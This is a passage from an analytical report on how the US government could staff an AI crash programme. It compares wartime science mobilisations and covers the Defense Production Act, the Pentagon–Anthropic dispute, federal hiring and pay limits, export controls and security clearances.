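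In the summer of 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple design it had planned, in which a gun fires one piece into another. It had to squeeze a ball of plutonium with precisely timed explosives instead, and few people anywhere knew how. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in August and searched for explosives experts, mathematicians and technicians. People were scarce again for some months, until the design was ready and the project went back to waiting for plutonium. An AI project could likewise become short of people again if a training run failed in a way its staff didn't understand.

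Scientists were a tiny part of the Manhattan Project's huge workforce, which writers often mention when they compare AI to the project. Employment peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944, with about 84,500 people building plants and about 40,500 operating them. The scientists numbered a few thousand across all the sites. In an AI project, the builders and operators correspond to the people who build and run data centres and power stations, and the scientists correspond to the technical staff estimated in the last section.

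### Prisoners, free scientists and Germans in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union could use far more force than the United States, and its secret police used it on engineers. At the end of 1929 the police set up an aircraft design office in Moscow's Butyrka prison and staffed it with designers they had recently arrested, including Nikolai Polikarpov. The designers' fighter, the I-5, flew in April 1930. Prison bureaus like this one, later known as sharashki, spread after 1938 under the police chief Lavrentiy Beria. Inmates got better food than ordinary prisoners, escaped hard labour, and might be freed if their design succeeded.

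Judged only by speed, the Butyrka bureau did very well. The police had its staff in custody from the first day, and a new fighter flew about five months later. But the designers were already skilled, and the state had interrupted their careers by arresting them. The sharashki, or prison research bureaus, recovered some of the talent that the arrests had removed from Soviet science. Andrei Tupolev was the country's leading aircraft designer when the police took him in 1937. As a prisoner he designed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, spent months in the Kolyma gold-mining camps, where he nearly died, before the police moved him to Tupolev's bureau in 1940. Others did not survive, including Lev Shubnikov, whom the police shot in 1937. He ran the low-temperature laboratory at the physics institute in Kharkiv, one of the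 country's best.

By contrast, the leading physicists of the atomic bomb project, such as Igor Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, were free men, at least in the sense that they lived at home and drew a salary. Stalin's government ordered a laboratory set up under Kurchatov in February 1943. Fourteen months later it had about 74 employees, only 25 or so of them scientists. Kurchatov had trouble getting people back from the army and from evacuated institutes, but uranium was even harder to get, and without more of it a larger staff would have had little to work with.

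After Hiroshima, the Soviet bomb project became a crash programme. On 20 August 1945 Stalin created a special committee under Beria, with a First Chief Directorate to carry out its decisions. The directorate was in effect a ministry for the bomb, and it could take factories, materials and people from other ministries. Its head, Boris Vannikov, had run munitions production and had briefly been in prison in 1941. In April 1946 the government decided to build a secret weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, and scientists started moving there the next year. The first reactor ran in December 1946, and the first bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

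David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, cites a 1950 CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project. Most of them mined uranium. Prisoners built much of Sarov and of the plutonium plant in the Urals. Force therefore mattered a great deal to construction and mining, but its effect on the physics is harder to judge.

Stalin seems to have thought that scientists worked better for rewards. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov that the state could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. The government raised scientists' pay sharply that year, and after the 1949 test it gave the leading figures large cash prizes, houses and cars. Holloway also stresses patriotism. With their cities still in ruins, many of the physicists believed that the country needed a bomb to be safe from the United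 States. They were also afraid, since everyone knew what Beria could do if the test failed. Because these motives acted on the same people, there is no good way to measure them separately.

### Foreign knowledge, stolen and hired

The Soviet government also acquired foreign expertise, partly by moving the experts themselves. Early on 22 October 1946, police and soldiers in the Soviet-occupied part of Germany rounded up more than 2,500 specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union, along with about 4,000 relatives. From 1945 to 1947, about 3,000 German experts went there, few of whom had meant to leave Germany. They worked on rockets, aircraft, optics and nuclear science. Most were technicians with practical production skills, and only a minority had university degrees.

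The German specialists' contribution to Soviet work varied by field. A group under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal in wartime Germany, set up a plant near Moscow to produce the metal, which the bomb project badly needed. Other Germans worked on enriching uranium, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium instead. The rocket specialists helped the Soviets copy the V-2 missile, but Soviet managers then kept them apart from the main programme and sent them home in the 1950s. The Germans quickly gave the Soviet Union skills it lacked, but they did not lead the later work.

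Espionage supplied a design known to work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team copied it for the 1949 test. Holloway thinks that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. In *Stalin's Great Science* (2004), Alexei Kojevnikov writes that the spies mainly spared Khariton some dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium a bomb needed. In the early 1990s retired Soviet intelligence officers publicly claimed much of the credit, and Khariton answered that his team had a better design of its own, which it tested in 1951. The team had used the American design first because nobody wanted to risk a failure.

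Both sides of that argument can be right about different parts of the work. Stolen drawings let a team avoid failed approaches, but the team still has to check them. Beria suspected a trick and made sure the Soviet scientists did so. The drawings also could not supply uranium. Holloway reports Kurchatov's view that roughly 100 tonnes of uranium found in Germany saved a year in producing plutonium, which is about half the low end of Holloway's estimate of the time saved by all the espionage together. Stolen AI code or model weights might likewise reduce how many experienced people a state needs, but the state would still be just as short of chips.

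### Germany's attempt to get its scientists back

Nazi Germany still had plenty of scientists in 1939, even after driving many out, but it let the army draft a large number of them. The army called up Paul O. Müller, a theoretical physicist in the German nuclear programme, and he died on the Russian front in March 1942.

Werner Osenberg, a professor of machine tools at Hanover and a member of the SS, thought this wasteful. He had already indexed underused research institutes for the navy. In June 1943 Hermann Göring, who headed the Reich Research Council, put him in charge of the council's new planning office. *Werner Osenberg´s Visions of the "Totaleinsatz" of the entire German Research Potential* (Jung, 2017) describes the memoranda Osenberg sent to Hitler and other leaders that year, complaining that the country was failing to use its researchers. *Reichsforschungsrat* (Colby and Goudsmit,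 1945), a report by American investigators, identifies his office as the one that handled the assignment and deferment of research staff.

Osenberg's staff, which eventually numbered 298, compiled some 2,000 cards on research institutions and a list of army units that had scientists to spare. The main recall began only in the autumn of 1944, little more than six months before Germany's defeat. It brought 5,000 skilled people back from their units, and the office had another 10,000 declared indispensable so that the army could not take them. Osenberg's own projects from this period, including an anti-aircraft rocket warhead, failed in tests or never got past development.

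Historians disagree about how badly Germany managed its science. Michael Neufeld, who has written on the German rocket programme, warns against overrating Osenberg, because the council he served was weak in most fields. By contrast, *„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“*, a study of one metals research institute, finds that officials who are often dismissed as incompetent put the institute to military use early. Both could be true if well-connected institutes kept their staff while researchers elsewhere had nobody to protect them.

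The United States made the same mistake on a smaller scale, drafting scientists it later needed. Some of them were among the soldiers who came to Los Alamos from October 1943. But the Americans began recalling scientists a year earlier than Germany did, took them mostly from training courses rather than from a collapsing front, and had a working laboratory to send them to. After his capture, Osenberg gave the Allies his list of 15,000 German scientists, and the United States used it to choose whom to hire.

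### How long it took, and whether AI would be similar

| Case | Decision | Staffed and working | Time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | October 1940 | First meeting in November 1940, first echoes in January 1941 | 1 month, then 2 more | Reaching people and building the first set |
| Los Alamos | October 1942 | Scientists in place by April 1943, first experiment in July | 6 months, then 3 more | Construction, and later bomb material |
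| Butyrka design bureau | End of 1929 | Aircraft flew in April 1930 | About 5 months | Design work, as the staff were in prison |
| Kurchatov's laboratory | February 1943 | About 25 scientists by April 1944 | 14 months | War, evacuation and lack of uranium |
| Osenberg's recall | June 1943 | Main recall from autumn 1944 | 15 months or more | Finding people and getting the army to release them |

The cases are not fully comparable, because a prison design office and a radar laboratory were meant to produce different things. Still, the two American laboratories compare well with the Soviet and German efforts, even though the US government used the least force on its leading scientists. The Soviet and German governments first had to undo the effects of an invasion or of their own military call-ups.

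An AI crash programme in the United States would start with some of the advantages the country had in wartime, because no army has dispersed the researchers and the government could compile a list of them from company staff lists in a few days. On this evidence, one to six months seems a reasonable estimate for assembling a willing team, and the lower end is plausible if a computing cluster and a building already exist.

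The physicists of 1940 were unusually willing to join, and the war only partly explains why. The Radiation Laboratory began work fourteen months before the United States entered the war, as MIT News points out, and most of the top physicists had signed up before Pearl Harbor. But they had just watched Germany conquer France, and young men among them faced the draft. A government that announced an AI project in response to a rival's progress might persuade some researchers that the danger was comparable, while others would see the project itself as the danger.

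Money is a bigger difference between the wartime physicists and today's AI researchers. A physics professor who joined the wartime laboratory at MIT gave up very little, since he kept roughly his old salary and could expect his old job back. When the laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, most of the staff returned to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Some AI researchers hold shares in their employers that may be worth millions of dollars, and a rival company may be offering them more. If joining the state project meant giving up those shares, matching their salaries would fall far short of compensating them.

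Their employers would also lose more than wartime employers did. A university whose physicists left for the war had to find someone else to teach, and OSRD covered its costs. An AI company that lent sixty of its best people to a state laboratory might fall behind its competitors and never catch up, and no overhead payment would make up for that. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would bargain harder than the companies of 1940, which haggled over patents on what were often sidelines.

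The wartime government had to bring physicists together because no employer had enough of them, and none had a large laboratory for microwave radar or bomb design. Today each leading AI company has its own team and computers. Bush's officials favored the contractor that needed the fewest new people and buildings. By that rule, they would now give the contract to one of these companies and leave its researchers where they are. The wartime record therefore supports contracts or a lab takeover much better than a new remote laboratory, even though people usually cite Los Alamos as a precedent for one.

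## What the United States can compel and what it must buy

The US government could order an AI company to do work for it, take the company over under a new law, or hire people away from it. The government has considerable power over companies but far less over a civilian researcher who would rather resign, so it would have to win over most of a core team with money, good working conditions or a persuasive purpose.

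### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law people usually cite in this debate, lets the President require a firm to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other business. The section granting this power, 50 U.S.C. 4511, excludes "contracts of employment". The government could therefore make a cloud company run a state training job before its commercial ones, but it could not use this power to make an engineer take a job or stay in one.

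The same section lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities". That power probably doesn't extend to assigning researchers, even though research is arguably a service, because the preceding clause excludes employment contracts.

A company might also resist an order. Commerce Department rules let a firm reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that it sells access to finished models and has never sold a training run. The government would answer that the company regularly trains such models. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company this size, or up to a year in prison, which would concern its executives more.

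Other parts of the Act would help a state project indirectly. One lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order, but the power remains. A government could try to use it to get a list of who worked on each part of a company's last training run, which would save weeks of inquiries.

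Another part of the Defense Production Act lets competing firms plan together for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Laboratories that wanted to pool their researchers would need similar protection. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, Trump used this part in June 2026 so that munitions makers could work together on shortages. The official in charge had been preparing an agreement since about the previous September, so even voluntary cooperation took about nine months to reach that stage.

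The government can also use the Act to finance projects. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes five decisions of 20 April 2026 that made energy projects, including grid equipment and natural gas, eligible for loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. Trump waived the usual findings and waiting periods in all five. A crash programme could use the same method to get power for a data centre quickly.

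Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Trump invoked the Act's financial powers on 22 October 2026 to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026), so the Act was evidently still in force then. The priority power was very probably in force too, because Congress has usually given it the same expiry date as the financial powers.

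### Resignation and the draft

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a court halt a strike for 80 days if the strike endangers the nation, but it does not let anyone force an individual to keep working. A researcher who resigned from a state project might lose money and perhaps a security clearance, but the government could not order him back to work.

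Military service is the main exception, because the Supreme Court held in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude. The Selective Service System still registers men aged 18 to 25, but most people who have led a large training run are older. The President's authority to draft registrants ended in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. The agency's plans then allow 193 days before the first draftees reach the armed forces, slightly longer than the one to six months that the wartime record suggests for assembling a willing team.

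Congress could instead write a draft for people with particular skills, as it has done before. In 1950 it passed a law to draft doctors and dentists up to age 50, because the army in Korea was short of them. In 1987 it told Selective Service to prepare a standby plan for drafting health workers, women as well as men. In 2003 Selective Service proposed registering people up to age 34 and recording who had skills such as programming or foreign languages, but the Pentagon did not take up the idea. In 2020 a national commission on military and public service recommended voluntary ways of reaching people with critical skills.

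On these precedents, courts would probably uphold drafting AI engineers into the army, but drafting them into a civilian laboratory would be more doubtful. Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 for power to direct civilians into war work, and a bill passed the House in early 1945 but never became law. A President could hardly count on quickly getting that power for an AI project when Roosevelt could not get it during a world war.

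General conscription could still help a project recruit young engineers, as it helped the radar laboratory in 1941, if Congress exempted project staff. The exemption would not attract senior people, who would be too old to be drafted.

### Control of the company

The President can't simply seize a company either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could nationalise an AI laboratory, but the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars or more for the largest companies. Buying a stake by agreement is easier. The government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel that way in August 2025.

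A lawful takeover would make the state the researchers' employer, or the owner of their employer, but the state would have no more power to keep them than the company had. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers could start at a rival laboratory the next week.

Compensation might even encourage researchers to leave. AI companies keep staff partly by granting shares that employees receive over several years. If the government bought all the shares at a fair price, employees who already owned shares would get cash at once. The government would need to replace unvested grants with another incentive, such as a large bonus for everyone who stayed until the project finished a model. If the takeover law didn't provide for this, the project could lose the team it was meant to acquire.

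### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the government tested how far it could push a leading AI company, although the dispute was over the use of a finished model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms forbade using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill targets without human control.

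In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, recounts the dispute. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that he accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it drop its limits. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

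The Pentagon chose the security label. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also could not use them in Pentagon work.

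Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, and was misusing a security law to avoid the normal process for cancelling a contract. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company under the first law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law applies only where "an adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin found that a company openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary. She also concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

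The Pentagon won under the second law, a 2018 statute on federal purchasing. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Hegseth could exclude Claude. The statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic did so when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but thought its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought the law was not meant to cover honest and open enforcement of restrictions.

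Both rulings stood after the September decision. The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own work, but the company could still sell to other federal agencies. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon had a serious case. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that its maker won't stop it from working, and many people would say that elected officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. But the Pentagon had signed a contract that stated Anthropic's limits. If a supplier can be blacklisted for holding to agreed terms, other companies have less reason to negotiate honestly. Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply-chain risk, though the majority's reading follows the statute's broad wording.

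The government gained little that would help a state project. It stopped buying from Anthropic, but it did not get Claude without the limits or acquire any of the people who built it. The Pentagon could switch to OpenAI's model, but a project that needed Anthropic's training team would have no immediate substitute. Such pressure may frighten other companies into accepting the government's terms, but it may also put off their staff, some of whom signed letters of protest during the dispute.

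The appeals court refused to pause the exclusion during the case, partly because it saw the matter as wartime purchasing, so the exclusion stayed in force for more than six months before the final ruling. A crash programme could be well under way by then. The steel case suggests that a court might move much faster against an outright seizure.

### A presidential memorandum and its reserve

During the litigation, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law permits, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

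Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, allows them to develop AI themselves where commercial products don't meet their needs, and orders a plan for secure computing facilities. It does not set up a laboratory to train frontier models. The closest it comes to a mobilisation plan is an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of outside experts who would help the government when needed. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, had 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, a deadline it could easily meet because it only had to start the work.

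Two months later, the reserve was still not ready. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) reports, based on The Washington Sun's screenshots, that the agency briefly published a draft recruitment site by mistake in early December. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be citizens with security clearances, and could not advise on matters involving their own employers. Officials were still working out the other conflict-of-interest rules.

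Reservists serving on these terms could advise a general on when not to trust a model, but they would be of little use for starting a training project, which needs people full-time for months. The ban on advising about one's own employer is sensible, but it would exclude OpenAI's engineers from planning a takeover of OpenAI, even though they are the people who know what it would break.

The United States tried something similar in 1956, when President Eisenhower set up the National Defense Executive Reserve to train business executives to run government agencies in a war. The reserve was designed for mobilising whole industries, possibly after a nuclear attack, and it seems to have declined because that emergency never came. No president called up its members, so departments had little reason to keep paying for exercises and updating lists. An AI reserve would go out of date faster, because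 an engineer who left frontier training two years ago has missed several generations of models, whereas a manager who understood steel in 1956 still understood it a decade later.

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included Meta's chief technology officer, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time and a former head of research at OpenAI. The officers expected to serve about 120 hours a year. Unlike the civilian volunteers, reservists have accepted a duty to serve, and in a national emergency the President can order them to active duty for up to two years. Expanding the unit would give the government one of its few legal means of compelling AI experts to serve, but only those who had agreed to it beforehand. Many might decline to join once they understood this obligation.

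### Slow hiring

The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is the largest recent attempt to recruit technologists into government. It offers engineers, most of them early in their careers, about two years of government work, and planned a first cohort of 1,000. By mid-November 2026 it had about 500 engineers, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has started its own recruitment drive within the programme.

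The government hired five hundred engineers, more than the core team a frontier run would need. But hiring them took eleven months, and probably few of them have trained a frontier model. They could do data work and build practice tasks under experienced leaders.

Lack of interest is not the main reason for the delay, at least among ordinary technologists. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, the director of one recruiting organisation said it had heard from about 11,000 technologists who wanted to serve in government. She asked whether agencies could hire a willing candidate within two months, because people take other jobs while they wait.

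The US government usually can't hire outside experts quickly. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report from the legal research institute LawAI on bringing in such experts during an AI emergency, found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearances can take longer.

Each route also has a drawback for frontier staff. One lets an outside employer share the cost of a loaned expert but excludes for-profit companies, and therefore every leading American laboratory. A second allows consultants from such companies, but they may not do work that regular employees already do. A third, Schedule A, permits a wider range of work, but the government must pay the whole salary. Managers who understand little about AI then have to judge the candidates, and other agencies may be competing for the same people.

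LawAI was planning for experts to investigate an accident or an attack, so its needs differ from those of a training project. A crash programme would probably have the President's attention, and officials would find exceptions to many of these rules. Even so, three to six months is about as long as a lab takeover might otherwise need to start up. LawAI recommends doing the slow work beforehand, either through a reserve of cleared experts who train together and have job protections like those of military reservists, or through retainer contracts. Retainers could be quicker to set up because many of the likely contractors already work for the government.

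### Pay, shares and who signs the payslip

Pay for most senior federal employees tops out at a little under $200,000 a year, though special authorities can raise that somewhat. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and the most sought-after researchers could get far more. A typical OpenAI researcher who took an ordinary federal job would therefore give up well over four-fifths of their income.

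A crash programme could afford to match these salaries. At $1.5 million each, a core team of 300 would cost $450 million a year. At $10 million each, it would cost $3 billion, still small compared with the tens of billions a frontier cluster costs. Money is a problem mainly because the law limits what the government can pay its own employees.

Shares are harder to deal with. A federal employee can commit a crime by working on a matter that affects his own investments, even if he gains nothing. Almost every decision in a national AI project would affect the value of Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials can waive the rule in some cases, or the researcher can sell his shares. But shares in a private company are often hard to sell, and he usually forfeits unvested ones when he leaves. LawAI expects few people to sell for a short appointment.

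The simplest way around both problems is to leave the researcher on someone else's payroll, as Vannevar Bush's wartime agency did.

| Arrangement | Employer | Pay | Shares in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal job | Government | Just under $200,000 for most senior staff | Must sell, get a waiver or avoid related work |
| Special government employee, for up to 130 days a year | Government, often alongside another employer | Federal rates or none | Conflict rules still apply |
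| National laboratory | The organisation that runs it for the government | Government reimburses up to a limit above $600,000, with possible exceptions for scientists | The contractor's own rules apply |
| Fixed-price contract with an AI company | The AI company | Whatever the company chooses | Keeps them |

Los Alamos still works this way. The Energy Department owns the site, and a private consortium employs the scientists. A new national laboratory for AI could pay far better than a government agency, and the head of the agency funding it could make exceptions to the reimbursement limit for specialists the laboratory couldn't otherwise hire. But the laboratory could not offer shares that might multiply in value, so it would have to pay very large bonuses or recruit people who cared more about the mission.

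A contract with an existing company avoids nearly all of this. Researchers keep their employer, salary and shares, and the government pays for a trained model. The company can start as soon as the parties agree, and would need security clearances only for staff who handle secret material. But the government has to work through a private employer that has its own customers and possibly its own limits on how the model may be used. Memorandum 11's clauses against outside control would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. If the government insisted on complete control, it might end up spending months building its own laboratory.

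## Nationality and security vetting

Even if a government matches a researcher's salary, it may not be able to give them access to the work. Export law may require a licence before a foreign national sees controlled technology, and secrecy rules usually keep foreign nationals out of classified work. Citizens still have to pass a background check, which takes months unless officials speed it up. How many researchers a project would lose this way depends mostly on how much of its work the government controls or classifies.

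### When showing someone technology counts as an export

Under US export law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under the rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out.

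The regulations define "foreign person" more narrowly than "foreign national", excluding permanent residents (green card holders) and people with asylum. Under them, a French engineer with a green card can see whatever an American colleague can. If she is on a work visa, her employer may need a licence to show her the same material.

Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the technology might reach someone who should not have it. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the officials decide. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Military technology comes under separate rules, and the government's policy there is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

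AI companies have an extra difficulty, because a model can produce controlled information on request. A researcher testing whether a new model could help someone build a chemical weapon might get an answer that he is not allowed to see, even if the model is unrestricted. While other industries log who opened which file, Just Security recommends that AI companies log the questions their staff ask internal models and the answers they get.

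### Getting a security clearance

Classifying the project would exclude more people. Under a 1995 executive order, only citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so a green card isn't enough. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States would release to the expert's country, and only if investigators can check the expert's previous ten years. A British engineer might qualify, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would not.

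Naturalising the researchers would not solve this quickly. Most permanent residents have to wait five years before they can become citizens. Officials can waive the residence requirement for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, but the law limits this to five people a year.

A citizen can apply for a clearance only if an employer with secret work sponsors him. He then fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators look into his jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any criminal record, and may interview his neighbours, friends and family. Officials then decide whether to trust him, a step called adjudication. Applicants to the CIA also take a polygraph test, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

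The trade site ClearanceJobs published the newest averages for defence contractors in September 2026:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects about 146 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance. That figure covers a different group of people and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so the two totals are not comparable. Congress's audit office, GAO, has also found some of the official statistics inaccurate or incomplete.

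A crash programme would not have to wait for the full process, because agencies can let someone start work during the investigation after a preliminary decision based on fingerprints and the most useful record checks. These decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in spring 2026. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers start this way, though only around half of agencies supplied data. Permission to start work does not always include access to classified information. A contractor needs an interim clearance for that, and Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the government publishes no average processing time for interim clearances.

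The President can go further by authorising interim access, as Trump did in January 2025 when he gave incoming officials access to Top Secret intelligence for up to six months. He could do the same for AI researchers, and officials could move 300 files to the front of a queue of well over 100,000. The danger is that nobody finishes the investigations. Homeland Security News Wire relays a report that one aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

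Few applicants fail security vetting. The official who runs the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told a government and industry committee in March that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably (NISPPAC, 2026). AI researchers would probably do somewhat worse. Most applicants have chosen jobs that require a clearance, whereas many AI researchers have never had a reason to avoid drugs or to keep a record of their foreign contacts.

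Secure facilities may take longer to approve than people. An industry representative at the same meeting said that accrediting one took 12 to 18 months. A project that classified its training run and insisted on a new facility could have its whole team cleared before it had anywhere for them to work. This is another reason to use an existing site, or to classify only the few parts that most need it.

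### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration briefly showed how export controls could cut a company's own staff off from its models. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected. On 5 June, Memorandum 11, the security policy discussed in the last section, instead directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting".

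On 12 June, a letter ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Just Security described the order more technically, as a licence requirement for any release of the models to a foreign person. If the department was using the usual definition of "foreign person", employees with green cards were exempt.

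Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The company understood that the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could also find.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a national-security review. The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could issue a similar order for the next model.

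No public evidence shows that the order slowed research at Anthropic or made anyone leave. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* relays a New York Times account of staff asking each other what to tell clients and whether the government wanted the company to exist, but does not mention delayed experiments. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* says the company had not commented on how internal access would work for foreign employees.

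Eighteen days is also too short to tell much. Researchers could have spent the time on other models or on writing up results. A permanent order would be far more disruptive, since engineers can't do post-training on a model they aren't allowed to prompt or test. Anthropic could at least apply such an order more precisely to its staff than to its customers, because American employers must check each new employee's right to work and so know who holds a visa.

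### How many researchers are foreign nationals

The most quoted figure, which Just Security attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share without citizenship is lower, because the figure also counts naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

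MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses another measure, the country where researchers took their first degree. It covers authors of papers accepted for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 75 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States or China, up from 58 per cent in 2019. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a sample of 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is larger for smaller groups within the sample. Just Security credits MacroPolo with figures for 2024, but they don't match the original tracker and are best ignored.

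The country where a researcher took their first degree is a poor guide to their citizenship. Carnegie Endowment (2025), which updated MacroPolo's 2019 sample, calls first degrees "a rough proxy for country of origin". In the tracker, a naturalized American who grew up and went to university in Shanghai counts as Chinese, while a Chinese citizen who came to California for college counts as American. MacroPolo uses "foreign nationals" for people it has classified only by university.

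A government planning a project needs to know how many experienced staff are citizens, green card holders or visa holders, and which countries the visa holders come from. The companies don't publish this. The conference data also include university researchers who may never have worked on a large training run. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that a large fraction of a state project's best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, but the figures on origins can't confirm it.

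### Exclusion or graded access

The best argument for excluding foreign nationals is that one spy could give away most of what the project is paying for. A copy of the weights would let a rival use the finished model without training it. Training code and notes on failed experiments could save a rival months. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into large clusters.

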